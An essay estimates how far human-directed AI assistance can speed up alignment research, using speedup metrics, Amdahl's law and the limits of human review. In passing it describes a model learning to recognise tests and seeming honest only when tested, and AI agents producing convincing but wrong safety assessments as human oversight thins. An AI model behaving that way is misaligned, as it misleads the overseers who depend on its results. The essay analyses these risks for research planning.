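# How far human-directed AI assistance can speed up alignment research: estimates from bottlenecks

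## Human-directed AI assistance and the question of its limit

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Much of the daily work resembles other machine-learning work. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out that many of the tasks plausibly come down to writing and debugging code, using computing power and securing good training data. AI systems have become good at such tasks and now do a large part of them at the leading AI companies. People still mostly decide which problems to study, what the results mean and whether to trust the conclusions. Those decisions take time, and faster AI coding does not by itself shorten them.

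*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research designs and runs experiments, while conceptual research tries to clarify what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is the engineering that makes a particular AI system better behaved. Empirical research suits present AI systems best, and it shows most clearly how people and machines divide the work of a project.

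### One study in six steps

In a hypothetical example, a team has a new training method that rewards a model for admitting its mistakes. The team wants to know whether the method makes the model less deceptive.

The team first has to choose a problem. It could have spent the same weeks and the same computers on many other questions, so it has to judge that deception matters and that this method has a fair chance of reducing it. It also has to define deception. A model may give a wrong date simply because it never learned the right one, so the team counts an answer as deceptive only if the model answers correctly when nothing is at stake and falsely when a false answer would get it a higher score.

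Next the team designs the test. They will train two copies of the same model, one with the new method and one with an equal amount of ordinary training, and put both through several hundred scenarios in which a model could gain something by lying. Some scenarios should look nothing like the training material, since a model may learn to be honest only in familiar situations.

The team then codes a training script, a program that generates the scenarios and another that grades the answers. Next it runs the experiment, which means starting the training, watching for crashes, restarting failed jobs and collecting the output. Much of this fourth step is machine time, and a team with few chips may wait days for its turn.

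Suppose that the ordinary model lies in 30 of every 100 scenarios and the specially trained one in 12. The fifth step is to interpret this result, which has several possible explanations. The method may have made the model more honest, the model may have learned to recognise scenarios that look like tests, or its answers may have become so vague that the grading program finds no false statement to mark. A researcher who suspects that the model is recognising tests will read some of the answers, disguise the scenarios better and run the test again.

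The last step is judging how much the result matters. Even a sound finding can matter little, for instance if the method fails on larger models or prevents only lies that nobody was worried about. The team has to decide whether the evidence should change how anyone trains a model and whether to spend another month on the idea. That decision leads back to the choice of the next problem, so the six steps form a cycle. Researchers also return to earlier steps partway through, as when a puzzling number turns out to be a bug in the code.

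*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides AI research in general in a similar way. It sorts more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Judging the worth of findings has no phase of its own and falls partly under deciding what to continue. Alignment research needs a separate phase for it, because a mistaken judgement can put an unsafe system into use.

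### Which steps people keep

In human-directed assistance, people select the problems, interpret the results and evaluate the conclusions, while AI systems can design, code and run the experiments and draft the paper. In automated alignment research, AI systems also do most of the selecting, interpreting and evaluating.

Design is harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt counts inventing benchmarks and metrics as conceptual work rather than empirical research, because only the researcher's own judgement can show whether a metric is good. He grants that the two kinds of work are tightly intertwined in practice and that choosing the metric is often the hardest part. The design of the deception study can be divided in the same way. Deciding what counts as a lie is part of choosing the problem, since it determines which question the study answers. An AI system can work out the number of scenarios and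 the comparison group without changing that decision.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related contrast in his essay *AI for AI safety*. Alignment researchers can use the same coding, writing and brainstorming tools as everyone else, but he expects later systems to automate the whole research pipeline more fully, from generating and criticising ideas to running informative experiments and interpreting the results. His next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, defines two stages of this automation. An "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he takes from Jan Leike) is AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. "Hand-off" is the point at which people no longer play any meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. An alignment MVP can arrive without hand-off, since even very capable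 AI researchers might still depend on human supervision.

One of OpenAI's targets is human-directed assistance, and the other goes beyond it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had built the first, an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second is an "automated AI researcher", which OpenAI aims to have by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less human input.

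### Two hard cases

The definition is harder to apply to how people actually work. A researcher might receive the finished deception study from an AI system, with a recommendation to adopt the new method, and approve it after reading the summary. The AI system has then evaluated the conclusion, even though she formally approved it. If the model had only learned to recognise tests, she would not have noticed, and the AI system's interpretation of the data would have stood whatever she thought. If she treats the other human steps the same way, the project is automated alignment research.

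Epoch AI rates single tasks on a scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 4, the AI system completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. If that person stops paying attention but keeps approving the output, the work has moved to level 5 with no change in the official procedure. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns of this kind of complacency as research passes from people to AI, and adds that people are already not very good at catching errors in what models produce. Complacency also affects measurement, because a team whose members read less of the AI's output each month will record a growing speedup, part of which comes from skipping a human step.

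Carlsmith describes a similar arrangement in which AI systems carry the research forward without waiting for people, who evaluate the work as it appears and intervene only when they find a problem. The important difference is that the AI systems have taken over the selecting and much of the interpreting, so the arrangement counts as automated alignment research even though people really do evaluate the work. Human reading time no longer sets the pace as long as the readers find little to correct.

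The other hard case is the researcher who picks her next project from a shortlist. An AI system has drafted two hundred ideas and shown her the best five, so she never sees the 195 it rejected. Her position is much like that of a doctoral student who chooses a topic from a supervisor's list, where the supervisor has set the direction. The researcher is still selecting the problem, only faster, if she knows the field well enough to see what the list lacks and would throw it out if all five ideas were poor. If she would have accepted any of the five, the AI system has selected the problem.

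In both cases, a step remains human when a person's own judgement could have changed the outcome. Forming that judgement takes time, and a shortlist or a clear summary can greatly reduce it, but if the person spent no time at all, the step would no longer count as human.

### What AI does at the leading companies in late 2026

Of the six steps, AI now routinely does the coding and much of the running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company also judged that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. At OpenAI, researchers increasingly use agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) to monitor runs and fix technical problems, and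 one team has stopped holding office hours for stuck experimenters. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures effort, not progress, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than such counts do.

AI now does some of the design work. Anthropic's engineers still set the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and in one safety project in April 2026, AI agents designed every experiment after people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But longer tasks still need human steering. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

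The steps done by people have changed least. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. Anthropic calls the remaining human advantage "research taste", by which it means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratories. It analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026, and in a typical session people made most decisions about what to do while Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

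The boundary is nonetheless shifting. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026). This figure, like OpenAI's, covers AI research and development in general, so the share for alignment research could be higher or lower.

### Why the limit matters

Google DeepMind and Anthropic make using AI to do alignment work a central part of their safety plans, according to *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, which finds the same idea in independent plans by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. They plan to use AI because time may be short. AI may soon speed up the development of more capable AI, and in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* the evaluation group METR notes that some economic models predict as much progress within months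 as many years would bring at the current rate. Carlsmith argues that if making these systems safe still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, they will probably run out of time unless developers hold back or little safety work turns out to be needed. Some plans therefore assume that alignment research can go ten times faster or more.

Suppose a company has six months to learn how to align a much more capable system, and the remaining research would take people five years without AI assistance. The company needs a tenfold speedup. With a threefold speedup, it would complete a year and a half of that research by the deadline and have three and a half years left to do. If human-directed assistance can speed up the research by at most two or three times, the plan would fail even if the AI systems wrote code very well.

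The company could then delay the new system or let AI take over the human steps as well. The second option removes the limit, but also much of the human check on the results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, argues that AI agents could produce safety assessments that are convincing but catastrophically wrong, even if the agents have no intention of sabotaging the work. This is because alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which competent judges may disagree. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* observes that revenue can ultimately show whether capabilities research is working, whereas only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment. It therefore matters a great deal in practice how much AI can speed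 up alignment research before people have to give up the human steps.

Anthropic has already run into this problem. As Claude produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. The company likens this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. It also has far more new ideas and initiatives than it can pursue. Whether alignment research faces a low limit depends on how much of its time the human steps take, whether AI output adds to them, and whether a large number of easily run experiments can make up for slow human judgement. The question is how many times faster alignment research can go while people still choose the problems, interpret the results and evaluate the conclusions, and whether that is fast enough for the plans that rely on it.

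## What a tenfold speedup can mean

"Speedup" can mean at least six different quantities, and the same team can have a tenfold speedup by one measure and less than a twofold speedup by another. Ryan Greenblatt distinguished most of them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* in April 2026. Anthropic had just reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview without making clear what kind of gain it meant.

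### One team, six numbers

Suppose five people run experiments like the deception study and work a combined 200 hours a week. Before AI, they spent 100 hours coding and running experiments, at 20 hours per experiment, so they finished five a week. They spent the other 100 hours on the human steps of selection, interpretation and evaluation.

With AI assistance, each experiment takes only 4 hours of the team's time. The team still spends 100 hours a week on the human steps, with 80 hours going to 20 experiments and 20 hours to side projects such as an interactive dashboard and a website. AI agents do nearly all the work on the side projects, which would have taken the team 1,500 hours by hand.

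Speedup is easiest to define as the time saved on a given task. If an experiment that took 20 hours now takes 4, the speedup is 5x. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used this kind of measure to compare two Anthropic models. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a model that METR assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the older Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Fixing the task stops people from drifting towards work that suits AI, but the result doesn't measure how much of a researcher's week is spent on tasks like this one.

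Current-work acceleration is how many times longer a group would have needed to do last week's work without AI. In its week, the team did 100 hours of human steps, 20 experiments that would have taken a total of 400 hours by hand, and side projects that would have taken 1,500 hours. The team therefore did 2,000 hours' worth of work in 200 hours, an acceleration of 10x.

The fraction of work done by AI is harder to interpret. If AI wrote 90% of a team's code, the team would not necessarily work ten times faster. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Greenblatt guessed that engineers in this position would speed up by less than 2x, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. One reader doubted this for code that had been merged into a company's codebase, and would have been surprised by a speedup below 4x. The fraction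 also depends on which code is counted. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code at Anthropic at the time, but closer to 90% if useful scripts that were run only once were included.

Serial labour acceleration is the factor by which everyone would have to work faster, without AI, for the organisation to be as well off as it is with AI. One simple way to value the team's week is to take the square root of the number of experiments multiplied by the hours of thought. Doubling both then doubles the value, while doubling only one raises it by about 40%. If the five people worked twice as fast without AI, they would finish 10 experiments and do 200 hours of thinking. That has the same value under the rule as the 20 experiments and 100 hours they manage with AI, so the serial labour acceleration is 2x, counting the side projects as worthless. The rule assumes that extra experiments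 can partly make up for scarce thought. If they cannot, the figure is lower.

The two equally valuable weeks would contain different work. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay pointed this out as a flaw in the concept, since fast people without AI would still write less code than ordinary people with it and would do more of other things.

Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the staff would have to grow, without AI, to get the same result. The new staff would have the same skills and knowledge as the existing staff, but everyone would have to divide up the work, keep each other informed and wait for one another's results. A team of five working at double speed might therefore match fifteen people at normal speed, which is a parallel labour acceleration of 3x. A tenfold parallel acceleration is worth much less than a tenfold serial one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically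 accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold serial acceleration to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research that much.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster the field advances than it would without AI assistance. It is usually lower than the serial labour acceleration, because research also needs computing power. The team's 20 experiments have to share the chips that used to serve five, so most must be smaller or wait longer. If every team in the field were in this position, progress might be 1.5 to 2 times as fast, depending on how much the chip shortage slows research.

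| Quantity | Question it answers | The team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a given task | How much less human time does one experiment take? | 5x |
| Current-work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 10x |
| Fraction of work done by AI | How much of the code did AI write? | 90% |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more staff would achieve the same without AI? | 3x |
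| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would the staff have to work to achieve the same without AI? | 2x |
| Progress multiplier | How many times faster does the field advance? | 1.5x to 2x |

### Why current-work acceleration overstates the gain

If the team dropped its side projects and spent those 20 hours on experiments, it would finish 25 a week. That work would take 600 hours by hand, so current-work acceleration would fall from 10x to 3x. But by the square-root rule, the value of the week's work would rise slightly, from 2 to about 2.2 times what it was before AI.

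In a note published in May, METR (2026) calls such work a "Cadillac task", meaning one that people take on only because AI has made it quick. METR distinguishes three measures and argues that they normally come in a fixed order. The smallest is the speedup on old tasks, which are the ones people would have done without AI. The gain in value is larger, and the speedup on new tasks, which are the ones people choose once they have AI, is the largest. The old-task measure understates the gain in value because it leaves out the benefit of moving time to work that AI has made faster. The new-task measure, which is the same as current-work acceleration, overstates the gain because it compares against doing the same work without AI, and people would never have attempted much of that work.

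The team's old week of five experiments and 100 hours of thought would now take 120 hours instead of 200, a speedup of 1.67x. The gain in value is 2x, and the speedup on new tasks is 10x. METR describes a case with the same proportions but no side projects, where an engineer splits the day between documents and code and AI makes the coding five times faster. The three measures are then 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x. If AI only doubles the speed of coding, all three are between 1.33x and 1.5x. Confusing the measures therefore did little harm when AI was a modest help, but does more as AI improves.

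The order holds only if people divide their time to get the most value and know where AI helps them. They may misjudge where AI helps, or spend time on a tool now to get better at it later, and METR accepts that such factors could reverse the order.

There is plenty of evidence that people's work shifts in this way. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, lists some of the barely useful code that his colleagues now produce, including a diagram of all the dependencies in a project and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He also notes a lower limit on the value of such work, since someone who gets a 25-fold speedup on a side project, and spends time on it sensibly, must think that an hour of doing it by hand is worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of ordinary coding. An August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, part of Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*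 research, likewise found staff taking on tasks they had previously neglected.

In *My picture of the present in AI* (early April 2026), Greenblatt guessed that people at the leading companies might need 3 to 20 times as long to do their current work without AI. But he put the serial speedup of their engineering at only about 1.6x and the speedup of overall AI progress at 1.15x to 1.2x. Part of the difference is that people with AI take on lower-value tasks and work they previously lacked the skills for. AI-written code also tends to be sloppier and less well understood.

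Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long each contribution by 41 core engineers to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced person without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the engineers produced more than 24 hours' worth of estimated work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

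### Speed and value in METR's survey

METR tested the distinction in a survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026 and published in May. To measure speed, it asked how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, which it defined as whatever the respondent, the team or its leadership would find valuable. These were how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need as a replacement, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI.

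The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected an even wider gap. It gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That alone produces a speed gain of 3.9x, even if the website has little value.

The survey's evidence that the two questions get different answers is stronger than its evidence that either answer is accurate. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and in an earlier METR study developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Of the seven respondents who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions, METR could inspect public output from two, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. The answers about copies also did not clearly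 exceed the answers about time, although they should if a larger staff is a poor substitute for a faster one, so respondents may not have distinguished parallel from serial acceleration.

### From faster labour to faster progress

Even a correct figure for serial labour acceleration still has to be converted into progress. Greenblatt starts from the idea that if a company's staff worked X times faster and also had X times as much computing power for experiments, its research would go X times faster. If only the staff speed up, research gains less. His estimate for AI research and development is:

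R&D progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Both inputs are multiples of their original level. If compute is unchanged, its factor is 1, so a 4x acceleration of serial labour gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1x.

That figure covers better algorithms and training methods. AI also advances because companies train models on more chips, and speeding up researchers does not supply more chips. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Only the algorithmic part speeds up, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). To double overall progress, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast, which requires a serial labour acceleration of about 5.3x.

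The result depends heavily on the exponents. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse.

| Labour exponent | R&D progress at 4x labour | Overall AI progress at 4x labour | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |

With four times the labour, the choice of exponent moderately affects the estimated progress, but the labour needed to double progress varies almost sixfold depending on the exponent. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which would mean about 40x. Greenblatt doubts this if the company meant serial labour acceleration, and even with his lowest labour exponent, doubling would take only about half as much.

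Greenblatt's own conversion has changed. In an earlier essay, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he assumed that software accounted for two fifths of AI progress and that a tenfold labour acceleration would make overall progress 3.2 times as fast. With his April 2026 constants, the figure is 2.7 times. The form of the equation is also uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that labour can readily replace compute under one model, but hardly at all under another that accounts for the growing size of the experiments frontier research needs. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30x.

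The formula also describes progress at a single moment, before ideas become harder to find. Cotra's similar calculation, which treats labour and compute as equally important, finds that doubling overall progress takes a labour acceleration of 4x to 9x at first. She applies it to Anthropic, whose models had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she thinks sustaining the doubled pace may by then have required a labour acceleration of about 10x.

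### What carries over to alignment research

Greenblatt's numbers are for research into making AI more capable. The step that accounts for larger training runs has no obvious counterpart in alignment research. A company that trains a model on more chips generally gets a more capable model, but it doesn't learn from this whether the model is honest. So for alignment, the 2.15x in the example is a better starting point than the 1.75x.

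The labour exponent is probably higher too. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten research areas from 1 to 10, with higher scores for areas less limited by compute. The five safety areas average 8.1 and the five capabilities areas 4.5. Alignment theory, which needs little more than thought, scores 10, while improving the algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, scores 2.1. The scores combine one person's judgement with ratings by AI models, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. There are also exceptions within safety research, such as a full inventory of the concepts inside a large model, which might take more compute than training the model did. The paper still rates capabilities research as easier to speed up overall, mainly because its results are easier to check and more of it is engineering.

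If the labour exponent for alignment were 0.9, a serial labour acceleration of 4x would produce progress of about 3.5x, and tenfold progress would require an acceleration of about 13x. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, it would require about 66x, far outside the range in which he trusts the formula. An area that needed no compute would still require 10x. People in Cotra's time warp would also choose problems and interpret results ten times faster. Researchers do not do this merely because AI writes their code, so the assistance would have to be valuable enough to make up for the difference.

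From here on, a tenfold speedup means a progress multiplier of ten, where alignment research makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in ten at the old rate. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* defines it in nearly the same way. The old rate is the rate without AI assistance, so gains from additional staff or chips do not count towards the ten. Kwa calculates that tripling a company's compute, which currently takes roughly a year, raises its effective research input by about 1.6 times. The pace also has to last the whole year, including the months after researchers have made the easy discoveries.

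By this definition, the team with the tenfold current-work acceleration is far from a tenfold speedup. If the company with six months to do five years of alignment research relied on teams like this one, it would complete nine months to a year of that research by the deadline.

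## Amdahl's law and the ceiling set by human steps

The five-person team gained little because half of its original working time went to the human steps, which AI did not speed up. Computer engineers faced the same problem in the 1960s, when many of them hoped to build faster machines by connecting many processors. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that the gains would be smaller than they hoped. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were what he called data management housekeeping, and that share had hardly changed in a decade. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so adding processors would not speed it up.

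Amdahl thought that a machine built for a single purpose might halve the housekeeping but would very probably not cut it to a third. In a job of 100 units of work, halving the housekeeping from 40 units would leave 20 that extra processors cannot shorten, so the machine would finish only five times sooner even if the rest took no time. Cutting the housekeeping to a third would leave about 13 units and a limit of 7.5. Amdahl gave the limit as five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

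### From processors to research

Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote the law as a formula. If a single processor spends a fraction s of its time on serial work, and N processors share the rest, then:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

However many processors there are, the speedup cannot exceed 1/s.

In a research project, the human steps take the place of the serial work. Let the project's time without AI be 1, and let the human share, h, be the fraction that went to those steps. Everything else took 1 − h. If AI makes everything else a times faster, that part now takes (1 − h)/a. AI may also help people think, so that the human steps go g times faster and take h/g. Finally, people have new work to do, because they have to instruct the AI systems and check their output. This review overhead, r, is also a fraction of the project's original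 time. Adding up the three parts and dividing the old time by the new gives:

speedup = 1 / (h/g + (1 − h)/a + r)

For the five-person team, h is 50% and a is 5. With no help on the human steps (g = 1) and no review overhead (r = 0), the formula gives a speedup of 1.67x, the same as METR's measure for old tasks. As the time spent on the rest of the work approaches zero, the speedup approaches its ceiling of 1/h.

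| Human share of the project (h) | Speedup if the rest goes 10x faster | Ceiling (the rest takes no time) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 35% | 2.4x | 2.9x |
| 20% | 3.6x | 5x |
| 10% | 5.3x | 10x |
| 5% | 6.9x | 20x |

Better AI helps much more when the human share is small. If AI improves from doing its part 10 times faster to doing it 100 times faster, the overall speedup rises from 2.4x to 2.8x for a project with a human share of 35%, and from 6.9x to 16.8x for one with a share of 5%.

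Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the same arithmetic to chip design, where making a fifth of the work 20 times faster speeds up the whole by only 1.235x. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses it to interpret a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If a tenth of scientific labour consists of insights that must come one after another, the maximum speedup is 10x and the century of progress takes at least ten years. Liang thinks this matches the whole forecast, but five years would require a share of at most 5%.

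### A 100-hour project

To use invented numbers, suppose the deception study would take a researcher 100 hours without AI. She spends 35 of them on the human steps: 10 on choosing the problem and deciding what counts as deception, 15 on working out what the results mean, and 10 on judging how much they matter. She spends the other 65 designing the test, writing the code, running the experiment and drafting the paper.

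If AI does the 65 hours of work ten times faster, that work takes 6.5 hours and the whole study takes 41.5, a speedup of 2.4x. The human steps grow from about a third of the project's time to 84%. But the researcher also has to write instructions for the agents, read enough of their code to trust it and check that the grading program detects lies correctly. If this adds ten hours, the study takes 51.5 hours and the speedup falls to 1.9x. Faster agents could not make up for those ten hours, since their work now takes only 6.5.

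With 58.5 hours of review, the gain would disappear. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a similar condition for teams with more work than they can handle. AI relieves such a team only if it handles a large enough share of the tasks, and if reviewing its output and repairing missed errors take less human attention than doing the work by hand. Repairs therefore also count toward r, even if the researcher discovers the error months later.

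A tenfold speedup would leave ten hours for the whole study. If the agents did their part instantly and their work needed no review, the researcher would have to do her 35 hours of human steps in ten, or 3.5 times faster. With five hours of review, she would have to do them seven times faster, and with ten hours of review, she would have no time left for them.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), Africa guesses that AI sparring could improve formalization, the step of turning a vague concern into a precise question, about twofold. If all the human steps went twice as fast, the study would take 24 hours without review, a speedup of 4.2x, and the ceiling would be 5.7x. That assumption is generous, because Africa expected AI to help only at the margins with deciding which research directions matter.

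*AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might become superhuman, assumes that AI will eventually speed up AI research 2,000-fold. At that rate, a 100-hour project would take three minutes, including any work that AI cannot accelerate. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the forecast on these grounds and adds that the law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast. One commenter replied that they would expect pure mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster if someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them all at 1,000 times normal speed. That is plausible, but only because the copies would also choose the problems and judge the proofs, leaving no slow human step.

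### Doing more instead of finishing sooner

Gustafson revisited Amdahl's law because his own results seemed to contradict it. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Serial work made up 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the programs, so by Amdahl's formula the machine should have been about 110 to 200 times as fast as a single processor. The group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

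Amdahl's law assumes a fixed problem size, but scientists who get a larger computer usually give it a larger problem, such as a finer grid, and wait about as long for the answer as before. The parallel work grows with the machine, while the serial work hardly grows. Gustafson therefore compared the time of the large run with the time one processor would have needed for the same run.

The researcher could likewise use the time she saves to run more experiments rather than finish early. She could spend 35 hours on the human steps and 65 hours on AI-assisted experiments that would have taken 650 hours by hand. She would then do 685 hours' worth of work in 100 hours, a speedup of 6.9x, and the speedup could grow without limit as agents get faster.

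However, Gustafson's measure is the same as current-work acceleration, and it can overstate the gain for the same reason. A finer grid usually gives a physicist a more accurate answer. Ten times as many deception scenarios would make the researcher's estimate more precise, but they might not help her find out whether the model has merely learned to recognise tests. How far extra experiments can make up for scarce human thought depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Amdahl's law leaves out.

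### The objection to *Cyborgism*

An early application of the law to alignment research concerned the plan in *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) to speed up the field without building autonomous research assistants. Kees and Janus considered such assistants dangerous because the work of building them would also bring powerful AI agents closer. They wanted alignment researchers to think together with GPT models instead, using tools that left the direction to the human. Their main example was Loom, an interface in which the model writes many continuations of a text as a branching tree. The researcher discards the branches that go wrong and continues from the promising ones.

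One commenter objected that Amdahl's law limits the speedup from human-directed AI assistance because people are the serial component, and expected systems of autonomous agents to be more effective. The commenter would have been "very surprised" if the approach improved research rates by even 50%. Under Amdahl's law, a ceiling of 1.5x means that human steps take up two thirds of the original research time. The commenter cited the long tail of unusual cases that tend to make the last part of any problem hard to automate, but did not derive the estimate from a breakdown of research time.

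Another participant agreed that fully autonomous AI would eventually be faster, but thought it was not yet settled how far human-steered AI could go. This participant thought researchers should build tools and knowledge that keep people involved as far as possible. The two disagreed little about Amdahl's law, since the first was predicting which approach would be faster and the second was recommending what researchers should try to do given that prediction.

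The 50% estimate was also a guess about a particular kind of tool. Loom keeps the human share high by design, because a person reads and selects the text as the model writes it. Kees and Janus hoped that researchers would think better as a result, which would raise g in the formula. In the objection, g is implicitly 1. If the tools made the human steps twice as fast, even a human share of two thirds would allow a speedup of up to 3x, though time spent sorting through branches would reduce that.

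### Waiting within a project and across a field

Research can be serial both within a project and across a field. Some steps in a project have to come after others, since nobody can interpret an experiment before it finishes. Insights in a field may also have to come in order, because researchers often cannot ask the next question until someone has answered the last one.

Researchers can avoid some of the waiting within a project. The formula assumes that each step begins only when the previous one ends, but Wang notes that real workflows follow a critical path, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. For example, the researcher can work on her definition of deception while the agents build the training script. If all 6.5 hours of the agents' work overlapped with her own, the study would take 35 hours. That is a speedup of 2.9x, which equals the ceiling and is the most that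 overlap can achieve.

Waiting is harder to avoid across a whole field. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of those years can be divided into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

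In this model, 184 researchers who started on everything at once would take 25 years to finish. If AI did the 900 person-years instantly, it would remove 90% of the labour, but the research would still take 25 years. Someone who applied Amdahl's law to the total hours would expect a tenfold speedup.

Soares made up the numbers, but he believes alignment needs a lot of serial research. He thinks studies of how present models behave are easier to do in parallel than theoretical work. In the worst case, a field may have to train a new generation of researchers on half-right concepts before some of them find better ones. In his experience, leading alignment researchers do little to speed each other up, because each follows a different intuition. He guesses that assistants and operational support could roughly double the speed of one such researcher. A reader asked whether anyone had tried to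 estimate how much of the remaining research is serial, but got no answer.

AI assistance could still shorten the 25-year pieces, because even a theorist spends some time on work that AI can do. A piece with a 35% human share could shrink to about nine years. But theoretical work is mostly thinking, so its human share is probably higher and the piece would shrink less. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that such limits mattered less in the past, when a lack of research effort was usually the more important bottleneck. They may matter much more if automation makes research effort abundant.

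### Running many projects at once

A researcher with capable agents can start one project before another finishes. In 1,000 working hours, about half a year, she could complete 10 studies of the kind described above without AI. With AI, she could complete 24 if she worked on one at a time and waited while the agents worked. If she kept several going and always switched to one that needed her, she would never wait and could complete 28. The agents might be able to code and run hundreds of studies in that time, but each study needs 35 hours of her attention. If each also needed ten hours of review, she would complete only 22.

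Hiring a second researcher would double all of these numbers and leave the speedup unchanged.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the same limit to human oversight in general. The number of outputs that need review, multiplied by the time each needs for proper review, cannot exceed the reviewers' available hours. Training, tools and hiring can add reviewer hours, but not as fast as AI can add output. When output exceeds the limit, reviewers have to spend less time on each item. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Similarly, a researcher who supervised 60 studies in half a year could give each one less than 17 hours, under half of what its human steps need.

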